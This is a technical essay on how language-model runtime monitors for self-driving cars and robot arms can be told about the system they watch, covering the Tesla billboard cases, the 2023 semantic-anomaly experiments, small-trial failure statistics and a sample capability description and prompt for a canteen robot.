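# Informing language-model monitors about the system they watch: prompting, fine-tuning and joint reasoning with planning and control

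## What a language-model monitor does and why it must know its system

A runtime monitor watches a machine while it operates and warns of a likely failure, or acts on it. Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles have used such monitors for years, mostly as narrow checks on one sensor or one piece of software. More recently, researchers have used large language models as monitors. A model trained on a huge range of human writing can often identify an odd scene and explain why the oddness might matter, even if nobody has shown it an example. But it starts with no information about the particular machine it watches. Developers can supply this in several ways, from adding a few lines of text to the prompt to coupling the model closely with the machine's controller.

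### Two Tesla cases

In April 2021 the owner of a Tesla Model 3 noticed that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, kept braking hard on one stretch of road that had no stop sign. The cause was a billboard advertisement that, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, told drivers to stop for school buses and showed a picture of a stop sign. In the owner's follow-up video, as Futurism described it, the car goes from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road.

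Two months later another Model 3, travelling at about 80 miles per hour, displayed a continuous stream of traffic lights that seemed to fly out of the truck ahead. The truck was carrying real traffic lights, switched off. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that the car apparently never tried to brake for them, so although both cases involve the same confusion, only the billboard case led to a wrong stop.

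An autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns a machine's sensor data into motion. Perception finds and labels objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a manoeuvre, and control converts it into steering and braking. It is hard to say which component failed at the billboard. Perception reported a stop sign that was in the picture, and planning stopped the car for it, as it should. The stack failed to account for the relation between the sign and the board behind it, and arguably no component had the job of checking that.

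Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) started from these two cases in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They list the truck as an Autopilot disengagement, a detail missing from Futurism's account. They call such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of individually familiar things, such as trucks and traffic lights, that can mislead the whole system. Common driving datasets do not distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should disregard, so a perception model has no chance to learn the difference.

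This is also why the usual detectors miss them. Most check one component at a time for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data a model was trained or tested on. One family estimates the object detector's uncertainty about its labels, but at the billboard the object detector could be both confident and correct. Another family measures how far an image's visual features lie from those of ordinary drives, but a stop sign beside a road looks much like any other. In the 2023 driving simulations, a detector of the first family caught 30% of the semantic anomalies and the language model caught 92%, though the language model was nearly useless at spotting the object detector's own mistakes. A vehicle probably needs both kinds of monitor because they detect different problems.

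The gap also affects systems other than cars. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that lands itself on rooftops. A check on the vision system can confirm that it has located the landing pad very accurately even when the building is on fire.

Jalopnik's article points to a problem with waiting for each such failure and then retraining the system on it. A car that has learned to ignore stop signs on billboards may also ignore a real one in front of a billboard. Elhafsi and colleagues object to the waiting itself, because in a safety-critical system the first occurrence of a failure puts someone at risk.

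### From image to verdict

The basic monitor in the 2023 work has four steps, which it repeated twice a second in simulated driving.

1. It takes the current image from the vehicle's forward camera.
2. An object detector turns the image into a short text, a list of entries such as "a car on the road" or "an image of a stop sign on a billboard". The detector picks from a vocabulary that the researchers wrote in advance, with objects on one side and phrases for their surroundings on the other.
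3. A program inserts the list into a fixed prompt. The prompt explains the monitoring task and contains a worked example, a technique known as few-shot prompting.
4. The language model writes out its reasoning about each object (chain-of-thought) and then classifies the object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

Much depends on how the second step describes the scene. The model needs to be given "a truck carrying a traffic light", because "a traffic light" alone could describe any junction. A description can also cause a false alarm. The model flagged "a house on the sidewalk" because it took the phrase to mean that a house was blocking the pavement. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, can skip the written description and avoid some of this loss of detail.

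The worked example in the prompt has three objects: a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car, and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. For each object, it answers whether the object is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the vehicle's behaviour, whether the vehicle can drive safely in its presence, and whether it can cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres. The example classifies the cyclist and the car as normal, but the balloon as an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake it for a green light.

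The first of those questions is about the scene, and the other three are about the vehicle. The prompt contains almost nothing about the vehicle except that it is autonomous and relies on vision, so the model has to rely on a general idea of what self-driving cars can do.

### Counting the errors

A monitor can fail by missing a real problem or by raising an alarm over a harmless scene. Suppose that it checks 50 scenes with a real problem and 1,000 without (the numbers are invented for illustration):

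| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem (50) | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Harmless (1,000) | 80 false positives | 920 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 45 / 50 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 80 / 1,000 = 8%.

At a false positive rate of 8%, 80 of the 125 alarms in the table are false. The proportion would be far higher in real driving, where real problems are much rarer than one scene in twenty-one. A monitor that checks the road twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so the same rate would produce 576 false alarms an hour, too many for the vehicle to pull over each time.

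The reported rates also depend on the unit of counting. Elhafsi and colleagues treated the whole period in which an anomaly was visible as one case, and scored a success if the monitor flagged it at any moment in that period, but they counted false positives check by check. This is reasonable, as one timely warning is enough, but it inflates the true positive rate, which means little unless the length of the period is known. For example, if an anomaly stays in view for ten seconds, or twenty checks, a monitor that raised alarms at random on one check in ten would catch it about 88% of the time, with a false positive rate of only 10%.

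The driving tests counted an anomaly in view as a real problem, but for the vehicle's operator the problem is a failure of the vehicle. Sinha and colleagues stress that many anomalies are inconsequential, and the robot arm in the 2023 experiments failed about 30% of the time even when nothing unusual was on the table. A monitor can therefore be very good at noticing strange scenes and still predict the machine's failures poorly.

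### The same scene, different systems

Whether a scene is dangerous depends on what the system will do in it. The planner in the 2023 simulations stopped the car at the nearest point on the route whenever the camera detected a stop sign. This rule made every picture of a stop sign a hazard, and such pictures did make the car stop in unsafe places. A car that checked each detected sign against a map of known signs might drive past a billboard showing a stop sign without slowing, in which case an alarm would be false.

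Some direct evidence shows that the same scene can affect different systems differently. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reproduces the abstract of attack research in which false road signs on a digital billboard made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the road, while a Mobileye driver-assistance unit only issued a mistaken notification.

Current robotaxis differ in their weak spots too. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists a July 2026 recall at Amazon's Zoox over a failure to identify smoke, a recall at Alphabet's Waymo after its cars drove into flooded streets, and a federal probe of Tesla's software in reduced visibility. Some of these differences will reflect where each fleet drives, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Still, a monitor trained to recognize danger from one of these fleets would misjudge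 some of the dangers for the others.

The knowledge a monitor lacks can be specific. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the flood-recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The defect is in the vehicle's response to the water, not in its perception. A language model that detects the water, but whose output relies on the assumption that a self-driving car stops for water it has detected, will classify the scene as safe.

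NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a later recall over freeway construction zones, lists two possible causes. The vehicle may fail to recognise the zone, or it may wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards. To anticipate the second, a monitor would need to know something about the planner's priorities, which camera images do not show.

Sometimes a monitor needs to know about something outside the vehicle. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but a car may occasionally request a confirmation check first. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and the late responses added to congestion, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A monitor with only general knowledge of driving would not know that a dark signal, usually routine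 for such a car, can cause longer delays during a citywide blackout.

Newer language models will interpret scenes better than the one in the 2023 tests, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is several generations old. But a stronger model has no more information than a weaker one about a particular weakness in the system it monitors, unless that weakness appears in its training data, for example in a public recall report.

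### The problem as posed in 2023

Elhafsi and colleagues wrote that, to work well, their monitor must somehow be informed of the target system's specific skills, because a vehicle programmed for cities may fail in different ways from one designed for rural roads. In one error, the model classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because an autonomous vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". That is a fair statement about autonomous vehicles in general, but the danger in this case was that the vehicle would recognize the sign on the billboard and obey it.

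Their prompt did convey some information about the system, through the worked example and the order of the questions. They had four complaints about this approach.

It conveys only part of what the system can do, and only implicitly. The model can infer from the balloon that the vehicle may confuse colours, but not that the simulated car looked for the most prominent colour only inside the image patch around a detected traffic light. That restriction strongly affects whether a balloon across the street matters.

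Prompting takes manual work for each system. A fleet with two generations of hardware may need two prompts, and someone has to write and test both.

It carries the designers' biases and oversights. People write down the failures they have thought of, but the monitor is mainly meant to catch failures they haven't thought of.

A prompt written once does not keep up with updates to the system it describes. In 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as an interim response to the flood problem, and every affected vehicle had the update by 20 April, according to NHTSA. Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to officers directing traffic on 6 November and took its cars off US freeways later that month, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A prompt from March would have been wrong on all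 three points by December. Copying the release notes into the prompt is not enough either, because an announced fix may not work. Most of the school-bus violations now under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to the same report.

The first complaint is largely about how the 2023 prompt was written, since a prompt can also state a system's limits outright. The second and fourth are about labour and discipline. The third is the hardest to resolve, because even a careful writer cannot list a weakness that nobody has found. It also applies to fine-tuned monitors, because engineers choose their training data, and that data becomes more outdated with every software release.

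As more comprehensive solutions Elhafsi and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the model on data from the system, or building it into the autonomy stack so that it reasons jointly over observations, states and actions. They tested neither. Comparison with logged operation came a year later, from Sinha and colleagues. With prompting, that makes four methods:

- Describing the system in the prompt means giving the model a written account of what this machine can do, where it fails and what it will do in a given situation. The model's weights stay as they are, so an engineer can change the account in minutes.
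- Comparison with logged operation starts from nominal data, records of ordinary operation in which the system behaved reliably, and stores each scene as an embedding, a vector that places similar contents close together. The monitor flags a new scene that lies far from everything in the store, which shows that the system has little experience of such scenes but not that it will fail in this one.
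- Fine-tuning continues the training of the model's weights on data from this system, for instance scenes paired with a record of how the system coped. The knowledge then sits in the weights, and a change to the system may call for new data and another round of training.
- Joint reasoning gives the monitor the machine's state and planned actions along with the scene, so that it can judge whether this manoeuvre is safe here. Closer versions add signals from inside the policy (the part of the system that chooses actions) or connect the verdict directly to the controller.

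By 2024 the field had not settled on any of these. Sinha and colleagues described prompt design as still the standard practice. They worried that fine-tuning often makes a model worse on inputs unlike its training data, which are the inputs people install monitors for.

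## Finding out what the system can do and where it fails

A team has to find out how the system behaves before it can use any of the four methods. This applies even to nominal data, because someone has to check that the system behaved reliably in those records. The findings belong in a capability description, a written and versioned statement of the system's skills, limits and known failures, with the evidence for each.

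### What to record

A success rate means little without the operating conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its average score over a stated distribution of environments, including their objects, lighting and starting poses, so a different distribution can give a very different score. In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, both in clean scenes and in scenes with varied clutter, materials and lighting. One policy, FastWAM, had 198 successes in the clean scenes and 67 in the varied ones. InternW0 did slightly better at the memory tasks when the scenes varied (83 successes against 78), so developers cannot assume that different systems are sensitive to the same conditions.

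Whether a system succeeds also depends on timing. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that controlled the robot through software tools, pressed whichever button lit up in 90% of its attempts, but the simulator paused while the model computed. The model's requests on physical tasks took 9.2 seconds on average, and the hardest version of the button task allows 2.6 seconds, so a real light would often have changed before the arm moved.

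Developers should also give the monitor a separate success rate for each skill. Astra's average of 39% on the ten physical tasks includes both that 90% and a 0% success rate in 30 attempts at carrying a tray of loose balls. A monitor that has only the average will underestimate the first rate and overestimate the second.

Even for one model on one benchmark, scores depend heavily on the setup. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) collects results for Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark that range from 22.48% to 85.0%, with different tools, guidance and step limits. The group proposes that every result come with a "harness card" that lists these settings. The harness is the software that connects the model to the robot. The group also advises against accepting a system's own report of success. In one test it cites, two robot agents lost access to signals that showed whether they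 had succeeded, and had to decide for themselves when to finish. Their mean scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1. The outcomes in a capability description should therefore come from a separate check that the system cannot see.

The card also covers how often people or automatic rules intervene and what counts as an intervention. Interventions can hide failures. If a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the log shows a drive without a collision, and the scene may end up in the nominal data as an example of good behaviour. A force limit that cuts short a dangerous movement has the same effect. But a nervous operator may step in when nothing would have gone wrong, so the log needs to record the scene and the reason for each intervention as well as the count.

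Failures need to be sorted by type. Huang and colleagues use 21 types and classify each failed run by the first error it could not recover from. Fixed rules classify the clear cases using the simulator's records, a language model classifies the rest from video and action logs, and people decide the cases where the model is uncertain. A shorter list may be enough for some purposes. AHA, a vision-language model fine-tuned to explain robot failures, uses seven types.

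Sorting failures by cause can correct the obvious explanation for them. The policy G0.5 failed 190 times at the lit-button task. It misread the light in 90 cases and continued its old response after the light changed in 88. Only eight failures involved the press itself or its timing. A monitor with a camera might predict a misread light when glare covers the panel, but to catch an outdated response it also needs information about which button the arm is heading for.

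A single score can hide differences between failures. In a bowl-stacking test described in *SPECOLA* (2026), the benchmark gave all six of one policy's failures the same partial score, although two of them were opposite errors. Records also need separate fields for causes and outcomes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026) that a record of a missed grasp does not identify the cause. The robot may have relied on an old estimate of the object's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late.

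These results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. If a robot calls a language model over the internet, the model's name is not enough to identify that version. *ManipScope* (2026) notes that a provider can change the model's weights without changing its name. Testers should also record the date of each test.

### How little a few trials can show

Trials on real robots take time, and evaluations often have only 10 or 20 per task. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, ran language models on a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials for each model and task. One set of tasks tested skills such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, and another tested whether the models would refuse dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. The software recorded each trial's configuration, the model's observations and actions, and the reason the trial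 ended. These records are useful for writing a capability description.

Twenty trials per task can reveal a large difference. Astra outscored the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on the skill tests, too wide a gap to put down to chance when each model had 80 trials over four tasks. Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose that a skill succeeds in all 20 trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this to 5% gives

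*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A skill that fails about 14% of the time would pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time, so 14% is the 95% one-sided upper bound on the failure rate. If the robot uses the skill a hundred times a day, this test has not ruled out 14 failures a day.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% one-sided bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
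| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

The same caution applies to the refusal tests. No model refused any of the dangerous instructions more than once in 20 trials (5%), except for an instruction to stab a baby doll. One refusal in 20 is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 22%.

If a skill sometimes fails, a two-sided interval shows the uncertainty better. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, for every possible result of ten trials. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from 24% to 76%, and nine out of ten with 60% to 98%. For claims about a single task, *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes, which narrows the interval to about ten percentage points either way when the success rate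 is near 50%.

Measuring a separate failure rate for each combination of task, difficulty and scene is expensive, even in simulation. Huang and colleagues ran Astra for 900 episodes across 180 combinations, or five episodes for each. Model fees came to about $25 an episode, so the 299 runs without a failure needed to bound one combination's failure rate at 1% would cost about $7,500.

Some methods reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and extends them to graded scores for partial completion. In work of this kind reviewed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 with continuous scores. But these reductions come from comparing two policies. The methods help much less in showing that a dangerous failure is rare, so it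 makes sense to use most of the trials on the skills whose failure would do the most harm. Trials in daylight also can't bound the failure rate at night, however many are run.

### Odd to a person or a failure of the system

Asking people or a language model which scenes look risky would avoid these expensive trials, but a 2023 experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues shows why the answers can be unreliable as labels.

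In the experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another. Its policy, CLIPort, had learned many tabletop tasks by imitating demonstrations. The researchers ran 250 episodes of each of three variants of the task. The first had only the blocks and bowls. The second added a neutral distractor, an object that looked like neither, such as a honey dipper. The third added a semantic distractor, an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head on a table with purple blocks.

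The monitor was the same language model as in the driving tests. Its description of the objects came directly from the simulator, so object-detection errors could not affect its output. The prompt stated that the robot's vision was prone to mistakes and instructed the model to flag anything with any similarity to a block or bowl, "just in case".

As a judge of resemblance it did well. It flagged 86% of the semantic distractors and 16% of the neutral ones, while the human labels were 100% and 0%. But its alarms had almost no relation to what the robot then did:

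| Variant | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distractor | 113 of 136 (83%) | 103 of 114 (90%) |
| Neutral distractor | 17 of 114 (15%) | 22 of 136 (16%) |
| Both | 130 of 250 (52%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |

Within each variant, the monitor flagged successes slightly more often than failures. Across both variants, half the episodes failed, and 51% of alarms (130 of 255) were followed by failure. With samples of this size, the two-point gap between the flag rates in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

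A better language model would not have helped much. A monitor that agreed perfectly with the human labels, flagging every semantic distractor and no neutral one, would have caught 136 of the 250 failures (54%) and flagged 114 of the 250 successes (46%). The researchers also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. It was much worse at telling the two kinds of distractor apart, yet it flagged 41% of failures and 34% of successes. If anything, it predicted failure better, though that difference could also be chance.

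The way CLIPort failed explains this. Its failure rate was already about 30% with no distractor, and rose to 46% with a neutral one and 54% with a semantic one. The policy did mistake the purple spatula for a block, but a lookalike raised the failure rate by only about nine points more than a neutral object did. Many of the remaining failures had no visible cause. The arm would reach repeatedly for an empty part of the table, sometimes with nothing unusual in the scene. A list of the objects on the table probably wouldn't distinguish those episodes from successful ones.

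The driving tests had not exposed this problem, because every anomaly the researchers staged there also made the car stop somewhere unsafe.

CLIPort and the language model are both old by now, but newer policies also fail where people would not expect it. Huang and colleagues tested X-VLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions. It folded a cloth correctly in 97 of 100 episodes at the easy level, 1 of 100 at the medium level and 94 of 100 at the hard level. They suggest that its learned motion suits the rectangular and hexagonal folds but not the diagonal fold of the medium level.

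Testers should therefore label a scene by running the system on it and recording whether it failed. A single run gives a noisy label. With a policy like CLIPort, nearly a third of ordinary scenes would be labeled failures. In simulation, testers can run each scene several times and record the failure rate, then remove the odd object and run the scene again to see what difference the object made. They should also record the oddities that turn out to be harmless, because a monitor with only general knowledge will raise false alarms in those scenes.

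### A form that a model can read

Written descriptions can be vaguer than their writers realise. For *Robotic capabilities framework* (2025), three researchers independently described the same four commercial robots. They disagreed over whether a box-handling robot made decisions or merely changed its behaviour, and over what counted as learning. Numerical limits leave less room for such disagreement. A test prompt in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives a payload of 10 kg per arm, requires both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg and rules out heavier objects.

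Developers can generate some of the description automatically. *EMOS* (2024) introduced the "robot resume", a file that describes a robot's mobility, perception and manipulation abilities in words and numbers. A program and a language model produce it from the robot's URDF, a standard file that lists its parts and joints. The resume can include how far an arm reaches, but developers can't work out from a parts list how often the gripper drops a glass.

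The scheme in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) records what must be true before each action and what should be true afterwards, and a monitor can compare both with the scene. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) suggests writing some limits, such as a maximum drill diameter, as checks in the program, so that a violation raises an error whether or not the language model accounted for the limit.

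Evidence of reliability has to come from trials. Huang and colleagues summarise their trials in "model profile cards", which show success by task and difficulty, the most frequent failure types and the step at which runs fail. *RoboArena* (2025) prompts a language model to write a similar report from evaluation sessions and cite the session behind each common failure, so that readers can check it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) distinguishes a robot's own estimate of its success from recorded results on related tasks. A capability description should also make this distinction, because a monitor may otherwise mistake the estimate for a recorded result.

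The example below describes an invented robot that clears tables in a canteen. The upper bounds on the failure rate are one-sided 95% bounds calculated from the counts. Where possible, the entry for a known failure includes what the robot does next, because that response may be the source of danger, as it was in Waymo's flood recall.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One arm, two cameras. Software 4.2.1, gripper revision C. Tested 3–21 September 2026. |
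| Valid until | Any change to the policy, cameras or gripper. |
| Operating conditions | Indoors, 200–800 lux, dry tables, objects up to 1.5 kg. |
| Pick up an opaque cup | 6 failures in 300 trials (2%, upper bound 4%). |
| Pick up a clear glass | 14 failures in 40 trials (35%, upper bound 49%). |
| Put a tray on the rack | 0 failures in 20 trials (upper bound 14%). |
| Stop when a person comes within 1 m | 0 failures in 20 trials (upper bound 14%). |
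| Interventions | 31 in 410 hours of operation: staff stopped the arm 19 times and the force limit stopped it 12 times. An intervention is any event in which something other than the policy changes or ends a movement. |
| Known failure: clear glass | The gripper closes beside the glass, usually in light from the side (11 of the 14 glass failures). The arm then continues to the rack with nothing in the gripper. |
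| Known failure: empty reach | The arm reaches for an empty part of the table (4 of the 6 cup failures) and tries again until staff stop it. No visible cause. |
| Odd but harmless so far | Mugs shaped like animals: 0 failures in 59 trials (upper bound 5%). |
| Not tested | Wet tables, light below 200 lux, stacked cups. |
| Evidence | Trial records 001–439, all on the real robot. A person judged each outcome from video. No figures are estimates by the robot. |

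## Describing the system in the prompt

The simplest way to use a capability description is to put it, or a shortened version, in the monitor's prompt. This is quick, but the model may overlook a line of the description or apply it to the wrong scene. Most of the method's problems come from these two errors.

### The parts of the prompt

A full prompt has five parts:

1. a role, which covers the machine that the model watches, the kind of trouble to look for, and the fact that something else controls the machine;
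2. a capability description;
3. worked examples, each a scene with the answers that the designers want;
4. a fixed set of questions that the model answers about each object before it reaches a verdict;
5. an output format that a program can read.

Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, give a template for the second part, taken from the instructions for a robot planner. Its six short lines cover the robot's mobile base, its single arm and gripper, its maximum payload (100 kg), its maximum reach (0.8 m from the front of the base), what it cannot do (climb, jump or reach behind obstacles) and what it can do (for example pick, place, push and open doors). The numbers and the "cannot" line leave little room for interpretation. This may be enough for a planner, but a monitor also needs information about likely failures, because "can pick" is true even of a robot that drops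 every third glass.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) sorts a robot's operating limits into eight types: payload, the size and material of the gripper, the space the robot may move in, the objects it may handle, temperature, jobs that need more than one arm, working rules such as sterility, and combinations of these. These types are a helpful checklist for describing a robot's limits in the prompt.

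For the invented canteen robot, the prompt might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You monitor a robot arm that clears tables in a canteen. You do not control it. Look for anything in the scene that is likely to make this robot fail. |
| Capability description | Software 4.2.1, gripper revision C. Test conditions: indoors, 200–800 lux, dry tables, objects up to 1.5 kg. Opaque cups: 6 failures in 300 trials. Clear glasses: 14 failures in 40, mostly in light from the side. The gripper closes beside the glass, and the arm continues to the rack with nothing in it. Mugs shaped like animals: 0 failures in 59. Not tested: wet tables, light below 200 lux, stacked cups. |
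| Worked examples | A clear glass beside a sunny window: known failure. A mug shaped like an elephant: normal. Two cups, one inside the other: not tested. (Each example includes answers to the questions below.) |
| Questions for each object | 1. What is it, and where is it? 2. Which line of the description applies to it? Copy the line or write "none". 3. What will this robot probably do? 4. What harm could follow? |
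| Output | For each object, one label: normal, known failure, not tested, or other concern. |

The second question makes the answers easier to check, because someone reading the log can see which line the model relied on. An answer of "none" shows that the verdict rests on general knowledge. The third question covers the robot's own response, as the entries for known failures do. One example is an odd but harmless object, included to discourage false alarms.

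The monitor outputs a set of labels so that an ordinary program can decide which of them should stop the arm, and the team can change that rule without editing the prompt. Code should also check any limit on a quantity that a sensor can measure. For example, once the arm has lifted an object, the code can compare the measured load with the 1.5 kg limit.

### What the 2023 driving prompt conveyed

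Elhafsi and colleagues' driving prompt has every part except the capability description. It begins with the role, "I am the fault monitor for a vision-based autonomous vehicle", and the job, which is to find anything that could make the vehicle act unsafely, unpredictably or against traffic rules. It defines an anomaly as an observation that might harm the vehicle's performance. The worked example follows, with answers to the four questions described earlier for the cyclist, the car and the pedestrian with the green balloon. The prompt ends with the current scene.

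The balloon example conveys a weakness of the vehicle that the prompt never states as a fact. It describes a balloon as a reasonable thing for a pedestrian to carry, so rarity is not what makes the balloon an anomaly. The possible confusion with a green light comes up only with the question about the vehicle's behaviour. A model that generalises well could learn from this that even ordinary objects can be dangerous to this vehicle.

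The example's reasoning about the other two objects is less helpful. According to the example, the cyclist cannot influence the vehicle because he is on the sidewalk, not the road, and the car is harmless because autonomous vehicles "are programmed to appropriately drive and interact with other cars". Both answers are reasonable for those objects, but as general rules they are wrong for a vehicle that stops for a picture of a stop sign at the roadside. The prompt also has no example of a strange but harmless object, and its only example scene ends with the verdict "Anomaly", which may make the model more likely to raise alarms.

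The prompt also switches from the monitor's voice to the vehicle's in the line that introduces the current scene, "I am driving on the road and I see". This could blur the difference between what the model can recognise and what the vehicle can, so it is safer to distinguish the two throughout.

An explicit description of the simulated car could have been very short:

- The car stops at the nearest point on its route whenever its camera detects a stop sign, including a picture of one.
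- It reads a traffic light by finding the most prominent of red, yellow and green in the part of the image where it detected the light.
- It does not check whether a sign or light is in use.

If the prompt had included the first line, a model would have had much less reason to classify a stop sign on a billboard as harmless. Elhafsi and colleagues did not try this with the car.

The prompt for the robot arm did include an explicit warning that the arm's vision might mistake lookalikes for blocks or bowls. It had no worked examples, but its template made the model describe each object, explain how its shape and colour compared with those of the blocks and bowls, and only then answer yes or no. The model was comparing words rather than appearances, which caused some errors. For example, it decided that a "light brown fedora" could not pass for an orange bowl because the colours had different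 names, though they looked alike. The alarms also did not predict the arm's failures, because lookalikes explained only a small part of them.

### The CARLA test

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the driving prompt in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 20 ordinary episodes, half with stop signs and half with traffic lights, and 49 episodes with an anomaly. In 16 of these the car passed a billboard or poster with a stop sign on it, and in 18 it met a truck carrying a traffic light. In the other 15 it met an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train.

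This produced 50 periods with an anomaly in view and 1,585 checks with none in view. The researchers ran the monitor twice, first with scene descriptions from the object detector and then with perfect descriptions from the simulator.

| Scenes | Caught, detector's descriptions | False positive rate, detector's descriptions | Caught, perfect descriptions | False positive rate, perfect descriptions |
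|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | – | 9% | – | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | – | 46% | – | 15% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 15 of 16 | 14% | 16 of 16 | 4% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 16 of 19 | 20% | 19 of 19 | 6% |
| Strange object | 15 of 15 | 7% | 15 of 15 | 0% |
| All | 46 of 50 (92%) | 22% | 50 of 50 (100%) | 8% |

In the rows with an anomaly, the false positives come from the checks before it appeared or after it had gone.

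Two of the published totals are inconsistent with the paper's other figures, though correcting them does not change the overall findings. For the ordinary episodes together, the paper gives a false positive rate of 0.37 and a true negative rate of 0.68, but these must sum to one. The separate rates for stop signs and traffic lights combine to 0.32, which also fits the overall 22%, so 0.37 is probably an error. With perfect descriptions, the five rows combine to about 7%. The paper gives 8%, which matches the total without the strange-object episodes.

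Most of the errors began before the language model received any text. The detector often added "on a billboard" to a label when there was none, perhaps because the simulator's lighting made the background look flat. A real stop sign then reached the model as "an image of a stop sign on a billboard", and the model raised an alarm, as it should for that text. Perfect descriptions removed all four misses and nearly two thirds of the false alarms. Describing the vehicle better in the prompt would not have prevented those errors. In the 15% at ordinary traffic lights, however, the description was correct and the model still raised the alarm.

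Giving images directly to a vision-language model avoids the written list, but such models make their own mistakes. Jindal and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all leading models in September 2025, to name the most likely injury in short scenarios based on hospital reports. The models were right 92.3% of the time on average when the scenarios were written. On generated videos of similar accidents, accuracy was 27% lower for Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini. The written scenarios include facts already selected for their relevance, so these results don't show that a detector's list would work better than the image. They do suggest testing a monitor on video from the machine itself before assuming that the perception problem is solved.

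### How good was the result?

The 92% looks better than it is because, as noted earlier, Elhafsi and colleagues counted a single alarm as a hit for the whole period. Suppose that an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, or ten checks. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would catch it with probability

1 − 0.78^10 ≈ 0.92,

which is the rate the language model achieved. This comparison is a little harsh, since the false positive rate in the episodes with an anomaly was only 12%, and random alarms at that rate would catch 72%. The paper describes the anomalies only as visible for a short time, so the right number of checks is uncertain.

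The run with perfect descriptions is more convincing because it caught all 50 anomalies. Random alarms at its false positive rate of 8% would catch about 57% of them in ten checks.

The researchers also tested a detector that measures how far an image's visual features lie from those of ordinary drives. Comparing it with the language model avoids the counting problem because both were held to the same rule. The detector's overall false positive rate was 21%, almost the same as the language model's, but it caught only 48% of the anomalies. So the language model did have an advantage, at least in these simulations. However, its 22% false positive rate may not be usable, since at two checks a second it would mean a false alarm every two or three seconds on an ordinary road.

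### Copied answers and changed orders

The model missed the danger of a stop sign on a billboard, on the grounds that the vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". This wording is close to that of the worked example, in which the vehicle "should be able to drive safely" near cyclists and other cars. Elhafsi and colleagues do not connect the two, but they report that the model's justifications often stayed close to the reasoning in the examples and added little. The model probably took this form of answer from the harmless objects in the example and applied it to a dangerous one.

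When the monitor copies an example from its prompt in every answer, it becomes better at detecting the failures its designers already knew about, but perhaps worse at detecting others.

Without examples, the answers were the most inventive but also less relevant to the task and less reliable, which limited their use for detecting anomalies. The researchers managed this trade-off by adjusting the prompt. They kept the worked example for the car but dropped the examples for the arm, because household objects vary far more than traffic lights and signs do. The arm's prompt still used the fixed template. That seems a sensible compromise where objects are hard to predict, because questions can steer the reasoning without supplying ready-made answers. Another option is to choose examples that resemble the current scene, which requires a store of past cases.

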